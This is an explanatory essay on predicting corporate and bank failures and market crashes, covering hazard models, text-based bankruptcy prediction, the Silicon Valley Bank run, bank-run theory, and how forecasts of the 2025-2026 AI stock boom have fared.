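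The warning comes from the distance between the value of the assets, V, and a known threshold. Critical slowing down would not help, because nothing in the model pulls the assets back to a normal level after a bad year, so there is no recovery rate to measure. Nobody can observe V directly, so analysts estimate it from the share price and its fluctuations.

Campbell and colleagues used a more flexible method, a hazard model. It estimates the chance that a firm fails in a given month if it has survived until then:

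p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α − βx))

Here x stands for eight measures of the firm, including profits, debts, cash, recent share returns and volatility, and β for their weights. A model like Altman's uses each firm's figures from a single date, while a hazard model uses them from every month. If a firm had poor figures for two years before it failed, the earlier months count as evidence that firms can survive such figures. Campbell and colleagues fitted the hazard model to 1.7 million monthly records from 1963 to 2003, with 1,614 failures. In the forecast for the next month, raising a firm's debts from 50 to 80 per cent of its assets multiplied the odds of failure by about 2.7, if nothing else changed. Adding Merton's distance to default improved the model relatively little.

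The forecasts' accuracy, measured by a pseudo-R² (a version of R² for yes-or-no outcomes), fell from 0.31 for failure in the next month to 0.19 six months ahead, 0.11 a year ahead and 0.04 three years ahead. The long forecasts are especially hard because they concern failure in one particular month, not at any time within three years. A firm's debts and recent share returns lost importance fastest, while its size and volatility still helped predict failure three years ahead.

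### What machine learning adds

Company accounts describe the past, but managers must also write about the risks they foresee. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives*, scored the text of American annual reports for phrases such as "substantial doubt" or "covenant breach". Of 40,475 reports for 2010 to 2021, 128 came from firms that filed for bankruptcy within a year.

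The measure of accuracy was AUC, the ranking measure from the beehive study, on which guessing scores 0.5. In the main test, a model with five accounting ratios reached an AUC of 0.83, and adding the text score raised it to 0.90. With the text score, the tenth of firms with the highest predicted risk included 22 of the 34 bankruptcies in the test data, compared with 15 without it. But that tenth contained about 765 firms, so 97 per cent of them did not go bankrupt within the year.

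As with models of banking crises, tests on later years are fairer. *Bankruptcy Prediction via Hybrid Resampling and Stacking Ensemble Techniques* (2026) warns that a model may do poorly once economic conditions change. When Zhang and colleagues tested on later years, the text score raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.888, a smaller but still useful gain. Results were weaker for predictions two years ahead.

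More general models have not always predicted bankruptcies better. *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* (Kostrzewa, Furman and colleagues, 2025) compared models on more than a million company records from Central Europe. XGBoost and CatBoost, two established methods that combine many small decision trees, beat the language model Llama-3.3-70B at every horizon, and the probabilities Llama gave were unreliable. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so this result is weak evidence about what the best ones could do now.

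### Three days in March 2023

A bank may have only hours to find the money to pay its debts, while a manufacturer usually has months, because a bank's depositors can withdraw their money at any time.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as investors poured money into them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bank put much of the start-ups' deposits into long-term mortgage bonds. The borrowers were unlikely to default, but older bonds with low rates lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The bank planned to hold about 91 billion dollars of these bonds until they were repaid. Given the bonds' average sensitivity to interest rates, each rise of one percentage point cut their value by 5 to 6 billion dollars. Accounting rules let the bank leave these losses out of the reported value of its assets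 as long as it didn't sell the bonds.

The bank also had an unusually large share of uninsured deposits. American deposit insurance covers 250,000 dollars per customer at each bank, and many start-ups kept millions at Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve puts the uninsured share at 94 per cent, compared with an average of 41 per cent at other large banks. The House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) Failure* (2023) gives a lower figure of 86 per cent, or 151 billion out of 175 billion dollars.

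| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | The bank announces that it has sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and plans to raise $2.25 billion from investors |
| 9 March | Customers try to withdraw $42 billion |
| 10 March | The bank expects withdrawals of more than $100 billion; California's regulator closes it in the morning |

Withdrawals on 9 March equalled almost a quarter of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022. The bank ended that day with a negative cash balance of 958 million dollars, according to Fortune (2023). Those withdrawals and the ones expected on 10 March would have removed about four-fifths of its deposits in two days. Social media and close ties among the bank's customers seem to have sped up the run. Another bank, Silvergate, had announced on 8 March that it was closing, which made depositors more nervous.

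Some people had seen part of the danger. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had increased their bets against the bank since April 2022, when its bond losses began to grow. In February 2023 the Financial Times drew attention to the bank's large bond holdings. These warnings concerned bonds and profits, and did not predict a run in March. On 1 March, 12 share analysts still recommended buying the bank's shares, 11 recommended holding them and one recommended selling. The bank's credit ratings had been stable for years. The Federal Reserve (2023) later found that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had done too little about those they did identify.

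### The same bank can survive or fail

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained how a run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. Suppose 100 depositors each put 1 million dollars into a bank. The bank has 20 million in cash, plus loans that will bring in 90 million next year but only 60 million if it has to sell them today.

The first 20 withdrawals use up the cash. After that, the bank has to give up 1.5 million of next year's income for every million it pays out now. If w depositors withdraw, with w above 20, the others can still receive their money in full as long as

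90 − 1.5(w − 20) ≥ 100 − w

which means that w can be at most 40. If depositors expect fewer than 40 withdrawals, they can safely wait, and the bank survives. If they expect more, anyone who waits will lose money, so they all hurry to withdraw. The bank can then raise only 80 million, and the last 20 in the queue get nothing. In both cases the depositors' expectations prove correct, although the loans are the same.

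Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, because an insured depositor can wait without risk. Without insurance, a bank's strength depends on how much its loans are worth.

| Value of the loans if the bank keeps them | Withdrawals it can survive |
|---|---|
| $120 million | All 100 |
| $100 million | 60 |
| $90 million | 40 |
| $80 million | 20 |
| Less than $80 million | The bank can't repay everyone even without a run |

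Between 80 and 120 million, the bank can survive or fail. As its loans lose value, it takes fewer nervous depositors to make it fail. Someone who knew the bank's accounts could see this danger growing, but to predict the day of the run, they would also need to know what the depositors expected.

In Diamond and Dybvig's original model, a run could strike a healthy bank at random. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner changed this in 2005 by giving each depositor slightly inaccurate information about the bank's assets. In their model, depositors run when the assets look weak enough, so panic mostly strikes banks that are weak but still solvent.

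Silicon Valley Bank is hard to place in the table. Its bonds would have repaid their full value in time, but until then they earned less interest than the bank would have had to pay on new deposits. It could arguably have survived if its customers had kept their money there at low interest, but they had no reason to do so once they doubted its safety.

### How many failures panic can explain

If runs struck at random, nobody could predict bank failures from the banks' accounts. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) tested whether such predictions are possible, using records of 37,361 American banks, of which 5,120 failed. The records cover federally chartered banks from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024. The forecasts relied mainly on a bank's profits or accumulated earnings, its dependence on expensive funding, its past growth and the state of the economy.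 For each forecast, they fitted the model only to data from earlier years.

| Failure within | AUC, 1863–1934 | AUC, 1959–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.851 | 0.945 |
| Three years | 0.810 | 0.869 |
| Five years | 0.775 | 0.805 |

By this measure, bank failures are highly predictable, but they are also rare, so a forecaster who catches most of them will also flag many banks that survive. If the forecaster accepts false alarms for 10 per cent of surviving banks, the model identifies 92 per cent of the modern banks that fail within a year. Only about 34 in 10,000 modern banks fail in a year, so out of 10,000 banks the forecaster would flag 31 that fail and almost 1,000 that survive. Warnings about the weakest banks are much more reliable. Among banks in the worst 5 per cent for both solvency and dependence on expensive funding, 27 per cent failed within three years, compared with 1 per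 cent of all modern banks.

The model is accurate for modern banks partly because supervisors now usually decide when a bank closes, using much the same accounts as the model. Since 1991 American law has required a bank with almost no capital left to raise more or close within 90 days. The older data are therefore a better test of what depositors do.

Runs were common before the United States introduced deposit insurance in the 1930s. From 1880 to 1934, failing banks lost 14 per cent of their deposits on average between their last published accounts and their closure. But the model predicted failures with large withdrawals almost as well as other failures, so these runs did not happen at random.

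Correia and colleagues then asked how many of the banks would have been solvent without a run. The officials who wound up failed banks before 1935 recovered on average only 52 per cent of the assets' recorded value. Suppose a bank with that recovery rate owed 85 dollars for every 100 dollars of recorded assets. Even if closing it destroyed a tenth of the assets' value, and the business had been worth a tenth more than its assets, it would have been worth only about 64 dollars before the run, which is less than it owed, so it would already have been insolvent.

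With these two allowances of a tenth, runs on solvent banks could have caused 22 per cent of the failures. The share drops below 8 per cent if closing a bank destroyed no value and the business was worth no more than its assets. Bank examiners at the time blamed runs for fewer than 2 per cent of failures.

Panic therefore has a smaller but not trivial role. A run often determined when an insolvent bank closed. Panic may also have ruined some weak but solvent banks, as in Goldstein and Pauzner's model, and a model based on banks' accounts would predict those failures too. The study leaves out banks that stopped paying depositors and then reopened, although such closures can disrupt a whole economy. Its forecasts of bank failures were also too low for most of the Great Depression, when panic and losses spreading between banks may have caused additional failures. The low recovery rates do not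 rule this out, because runs on other banks could have reduced the value of everyone's assets.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank was unusual. Only 3 per cent of American banks that failed between 1993 and 2024 lost more than a fifth of their deposits just before closing. The bank's rapid growth was a warning sign, but the model might still have underestimated its risk, because the bank's two greatest weaknesses were largely missing from the figures the model uses. The bank was still reporting profits, which excluded most of its bond losses, and the model's measure of expensive funding does not count ordinary deposits as risky merely because they are uninsured.

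### When a forecast changes the outcome

A published forecast that a bank will fail can affect the bank, unlike a weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather. If a warning persuades 45 depositors to leave the bank that can survive 40 withdrawals, the bank fails, even if it would have survived without the warning. If the owners respond to the warning by adding 10 million dollars in cash before the depositors leave, the bank can survive 70 withdrawals, and the warning becomes a false alarm.

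Silicon Valley Bank tried to save itself by raising money. Depositors took the announcement on 8 March as a sign of distress and rushed to withdraw their money before the bank could carry out the plan.

These reactions distort any measure of a forecaster's skill. Suppose a forecaster flags 100 banks, and 30 of them would fail if nobody knew about the forecast. Ten banks that the forecaster did not flag fail whether or not anyone knows about it.

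| Reaction to the forecast | Flagged banks that fail | Share of all failures that the forecaster caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows about it | 30 of 100 | 75% |
| Depositors ruin half of the 70 banks that would have survived | 65 of 100 | 87% |
| Supervisors save 20 of the 30 banks that would have failed | 10 of 100 | 50% |

The forecaster knows exactly as much in all three cases, yet the score gets worse as the forecast's effect goes from harmful to helpful. Judging the forecaster fairly requires knowing what would have happened without the forecast.

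Correia and colleagues avoid this problem because they calculated their forecasts long after the events, so no depositor could react to them. But their results might not have held if someone had published the forecasts at the time. Before deposit insurance, depositors lost about a third of their money on average when a bank failed. The banks' accounts were public, and if depositors had studied them closely, they would have run at the first signs of trouble. Banks would then have failed sooner after those signs appeared, leaving less time for a forecast. In the year before failure, nearly half of these banks already had an estimated chance above 20 per cent of failing within three years. The forecasts were therefore highly accurate partly because depositors were slow to react.

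Shareholders may also be slow to allow for the risk of failure. Hilscher, Campbell and Szilagyi found in *Predicting Financial Distress and the Performance of Distressed Stocks* that, between 1981 and 2008, shares in firms with a high estimated risk of failure tended to do worse than safer shares. If investors had fully allowed for the risk, the riskier shares should already have been cheap enough to make up for it.

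American supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly because publishing a bad rating could start a run. This gives a weak bank time to raise money, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how often the ratings are right.

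## The AI stock boom of 2025 and 2026

Unlike bank supervisors' ratings, forecasts about AI shares are public, but nobody knows yet how most of these forecasts will turn out. AI-related shares rose by more than 500 per cent between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and their peak on 6 October 2026, according to figures from the analyst Jim Bianco in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026). Prices have since fallen a long way, but not far enough to show whether the boom has ended in a crash.

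### The fall since October

The Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, peaked at 31,361 in October. On 20 November it was briefly more than 20 per cent below that peak, as Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reported. Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, lost 14 per cent that day. The index rose by more than 6 per cent on 23 November, then dropped, and during trading on 25 November it was again 20 per cent below its record. ifeng's *纳指100较纪录高点跌20%逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元市值蒸发，芯片股领跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Bloomberg story, put the loss in market value at more than 8.5 trillion dollars.

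By the end of November the Nasdaq-100 had recovered to 27,065, almost 14 per cent below its peak but still up 7.2 per cent for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell much further, from a record 243.37 dollars in early October to 43 per cent below that in early December, according to *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch* (2026).

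Some of the fall came from news about Nvidia, whose chief executive left and soon returned. The company also faces questions about how its advanced chips reached China. Nvidia accounted for about 23 per cent of the Nasdaq-100's decline. But investors also doubt that AI will earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centres, as Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) explains. On 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20 per cent below its target, Nvidia fell another 7.8 per cent and the S&P 500 fell 1.5 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

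Recent price movements are a poor guide to what comes next. Phillips (2026), in *The Nasdaq-100 Is Doing Something It Did Only in 2000 and 2018*, notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 had dropped 10 per cent from a record three times in 2026, as it had in only two earlier years, 2000 and 2018. The drops in 2000 began a collapse that lasted until 2002, but prices recovered within months of the last drop in 2018.

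### How often earlier booms ended in a crash

The economist Eugene Fama, best known for the efficient-market hypothesis, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. Studying only famous bubbles can't test his view, because people remember them for having burst. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) therefore collected every large boom they could find in American industries from 1928 to 2012, including those that didn't crash.

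"Bubbles for Fama" divided shares into 48 industries. It counted a boom from the first month in which an industry's shares had at least doubled over two years, beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period, and risen by at least 50 per cent over five years. The five-year condition excluded mere recoveries from a slump. A boom counted as a crash if, within the next two years, the industry fell by at least 40 per cent from its highest point after that month. Of the 40 booms, 21 crashed.

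They repeated the analysis with other thresholds and with shares from 31 other countries.

| Minimum rise over two years | Chance of a crash within two years, United States | Chance of a crash within two years, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| None (base rate) | 14% | 24% |
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

The 80 per cent figure comes from 12 crashes in 15 booms. Even if the booms were independent, the true probability could be anywhere from about 52 to 96 per cent. They were not fully independent, because the same enthusiasm can raise prices in several industries at once. For example, four of the 40 industries that doubled were part of the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. The foreign data show the same pattern, though less strongly.

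Although a crash was more likely than usual after an industry's stocks had doubled, the average return over the next two years was about zero. The industries that crashed lost 42 per cent on average over that period, and the others gained 46 per cent. An investor who sold after every doubling would have avoided heavy losses about half the time and missed similar gains the other half. Selling looks better after a rise of 150 per cent. The 15 industries that rose that much returned 28 percentage points less than safe government debt over the next two years, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

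Greenwood and his co-authors then looked for features that distinguished the two groups. Booms that ended in a crash were more likely to have rising volatility, many new share issues, especially large gains among young companies and a price rise that accelerated towards the end, as in the log-periodic model. The researchers did not test credit growth, a useful warning sign of banking crises. Sales growth did not help identify which American booms would crash. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was 103 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026), but this evidence suggests that such growth offers little protection against a crash.

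### More data and a rival explanation

The results may reflect volatility more than bubbles. Richardson (2018), in slides for a research centre at the Wharton business school, pointed out that a crash is also more likely after a large fall in prices. Large rises and large falls both tend to happen in volatile industries, which often suffer another large fall.

Greenwood and his co-authors had partly answered this objection. Among industries with similar past volatility, those that had doubled were still much more likely to crash. If volatility alone explained the crashes, large further gains should also become more common, but the chance of another gain of at least 40 per cent was only 18 per cent after a doubling and somewhat lower after bigger rises.

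Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) nevertheless largely support the volatility explanation in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*. They extended the American industry data to 2024, which gave 48 booms, and found 52 more in separate records from 1871 to 1938. In both samples, prices were roughly flat on average after a boom. But after an industry's prices had doubled within one year, both large gains and large losses became more likely.

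They also looked at the American market as a whole and found 65 months in 232 years when it had doubled over the preceding three years. Within five years of those months, it doubled again in 7 cases and lost the entire gain in 10. The periods measured from neighbouring months overlap, so these numbers may come from only one or two separate events, and Goetzmann and his co-authors warn against calculating precise odds from them. In an earlier study by Goetzmann of 42 national markets, prices that had doubled within three years then gave back the whole gain only about 10 per cent of the time, according to NBER's *Market Bubbles*.

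Different definitions account for much of the gap between 10 and 53 per cent. Suppose an index doubles from 100 to 200, rises by a further 30 per cent to 260 and then falls by 40 per cent to 156. *Bubbles for Fama* would count this as a crash, but Goetzmann would not count it as a burst bubble, because the index has kept more than half of its original gain. Single industries also fluctuate more than whole markets.

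Both results are hard to apply to AI shares. At the average pace of their rally, the shares in Bianco's figures would have doubled in about 18 months, by mid-2024. A rule based on doubling alone would have given a warning then, and its two-year window would have closed before the peak in October 2026. That warning would therefore count as a false alarm even if a crash began at the peak, although a second warning could still prove right. Anyone who lists AI shares today also already knows which companies soared, whereas the 48 industries were defined more broadly. Nvidia has fallen by more than 40 per cent, but the rule applies only to whole industries.

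### Reading 170 years of warnings

Researchers at London Business School and the University of Cambridge tried to measure bubbles from what journalists wrote at the time. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they used language models to search some 796,000 articles from The Economist for those that discussed financial markets in substance. They then used the models to score each of the roughly 468,000 selected articles for signs of a bubble, such as certain financial indicators and the intensity of speculative stories.

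The researchers used three statistical models, which weighted these scores differently, to combine them into an index. They compared the index with 22 bubbles in ten countries, from the railway mania of the 1840s to the housing boom before 2008, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026). The estimated probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 was 97 per cent in one model and about 40 per cent in the other two.

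Grotteria and Othen's *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (2026), on the business school's website, emphasised the 97 per cent estimate of the probability of an AI bubble. But the choice of model can change the estimate from 97 to 40 per cent, and a simple average of the three models' estimates would be about 59 per cent. *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, describes 97 per cent as the most pessimistic estimate rather than a consensus. It adds that the same model gave 92 per cent at the dot-com peak.

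The study also found that the press exaggerates the risk of a crash. Sputnik reports that the articles implied, on average, a 20 per cent chance of a major crash within the next six months, while crashes followed 5.7 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore look for warnings that are unusually intense for the press. According to Sputnik, a crash followed every time the index rose above 40 to 50 per cent.

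This record is impressive, but the researchers knew about the historical bubbles when they built the index. The language models may also have been trained on later texts about them, and a model trained on accounts of the 2000 crash could score a 1999 article higher than a reader at the time would have. The Economist articles end in 2013, so the estimate for 2026 depends on the old relationship between press warnings and bubbles still holding.

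### A bubble has no expiry date

A 97 per cent probability of a bubble is not a 97 per cent probability of a crash by Christmas. Being in a bubble is a condition of the market, while a crash is an event. The chance of a crash by a given date is

P(crash) = P(bubble) × P(crash if there is a bubble) + P(no bubble) × P(crash if there is none)

Suppose a market in a bubble has a 15 per cent chance of crashing in any six-month period, and any other market has a 3 per cent chance. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the time limit matters.

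| Probability of a bubble now | Crash within six months | Crash within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 15% | 47% |
| 40% | 8% | 26% |

Under these assumptions, someone almost certain that AI shares are in a bubble should still expect no crash in the next six months.

People also define bubbles differently. Fama's definition requires an irrational rise that makes a large fall predictable. Goetzmann and his co-authors count a rise as a bubble only after prices have crashed. Their definition is clear, but it can't help someone decide whether to sell today. The press index measures how closely current warnings resemble those from periods that historians later called bubbles. If AI shares drift down slowly for five years, people could reasonably disagree about whether the 97 per cent was right. A forecast that AI shares will fall by 40 per cent before the end of 2028 would be much easier to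 judge.

### Scoring the forecasts

Few public forecasts about AI shares are precise enough to score. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had risen. A month later David Solomon, the head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, said that shares were likely to fall by 10 to 20 per cent at some point in the next 12 to 24 months. On 28 January 2026 the investment firm GMO (2026) argued that AI was following the path of railways and the internet, where euphoria had led to over-investment and then a severe market decline.

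That same month, however, Owen Lamont, a fund manager and former finance professor, said that AI shares were not in a bubble. By November he saw a 70 per cent chance that they were, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*. The technology analyst Luke Lango, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), was more hopeful. He said that sellers were "running out of ammunition" because bad headlines had stopped producing new lows.

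| Forecast | Result by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bank of England, October 2025: higher risk of a sharp correction | Can't be scored, because it gave no probability, size or date |
| Solomon, November 2025: a fall of 10 to 20% within 12 to 24 months | Correct; the S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its high on 20 November 2026 |
| GMO, January 2026: a pattern that ends in severe decline | Open, with no date |
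| Lamont, January 2026: no bubble | Can't be scored; Lamont has withdrawn it |
| Lamont, November 2026: 70% chance of a bubble | Can't be scored without an agreed definition |
| Press index, 97% for September 2026 | Can't be scored without an agreed definition |
| Lango, 1 December 2026: sellers running out | Open; AI shares fell sharply three days later |

Solomon's forecast is the only clear success, but it was not difficult, because falls of 10 per cent are common. A forecaster who predicted one every two years would often be right. The press index's high reading was for the month before the peak, but the business school published it on 25 November, after the Nasdaq-100 had fallen by about a fifth.

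Lamont changed his mind after the evidence on share sales changed. He looks for four signs of a bubble: overvaluation, a widespread belief that there is a bubble, an inflow of new investors' money and companies selling new shares. In January only the share sales were missing, since American companies had bought back about 1 trillion dollars of their own shares over the previous year. In the 12 months to 12 November they issued 2.4 trillion dollars more than they bought back.

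But SpaceX accounted for 2.2 trillion dollars of that, because Lamont's method counts the full market value of a newly listed firm. Without SpaceX, net issuance was 192 billion dollars. Lamont isn't sure whether companies are selling shares because they think prices are too high or because they need money for data centres. *Bubbles for Fama* also found heavy share issuance before crashes, so this warning sign has some historical support. Still, an investor who waited for Lamont's November estimate would have held AI shares through the first six weeks of the decline.

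Professional investors had also become more cautious by then. Bank of America's November survey found that the percentage of fund managers holding more technology stock than usual, minus the percentage holding less, had dropped from 37 to 12, the largest monthly drop since 2006. The drop came after prices had started to fall, so it is weak evidence that the managers foresaw the decline.

### The cost of leaving early

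An investor who sells too soon can lose money compared with one who stays, even if the crash comes. If prices rise by a fraction g after the sale and then fall by a fraction d, selling pays only if

d > g / (1 + g)

This leaves out dividends and the interest the investor earns on the cash.

| Case | Gain missed before the peak | Later fall needed to make selling worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100, sold at the end of 2025 | 24% | 19% |
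| Average American industry that crashed, sold after it had doubled | 30% | 23% |
| AI shares, sold a year before the peak | about 59% | 37% |
| American shares, sold when the economist Robert Shiller warned of high prices in December 1996 | about 100% | 50% |
| Precious metal shares, late 1970s, sold after they had doubled | 107% | 52% |

An investor who sold 100,000 dollars of AI shares a year early would have missed a gain of about 59,000 dollars. This figure assumes that the shares rose over that year at the rally's average pace since 2022.

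An investor who took 100,000 dollars out of the Nasdaq-100 at the end of 2025, expecting a fall of 20 per cent, would have been right about the fall. But if left in the index, the money would first have grown to 124,000 dollars by October 2026. During the worst of the selling on 25 November it would have been worth 99,400 dollars, so getting out had saved the investor 600 dollars plus interest. Five days later it would have been worth 107,200 dollars, and the investor would again have been better off staying in.

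Waiting for a clearer signal can cost more. In nine of the 21 American crashes in *Bubbles for Fama*, the fall began within three months of the industry's share prices doubling, and the shares lost 41 per cent on average in the first year. In the other twelve, they were still 22 per cent higher on average after a year. The peak came about half a year after the doubling on average, but Germany's dot-com boom lasted another 23 months.
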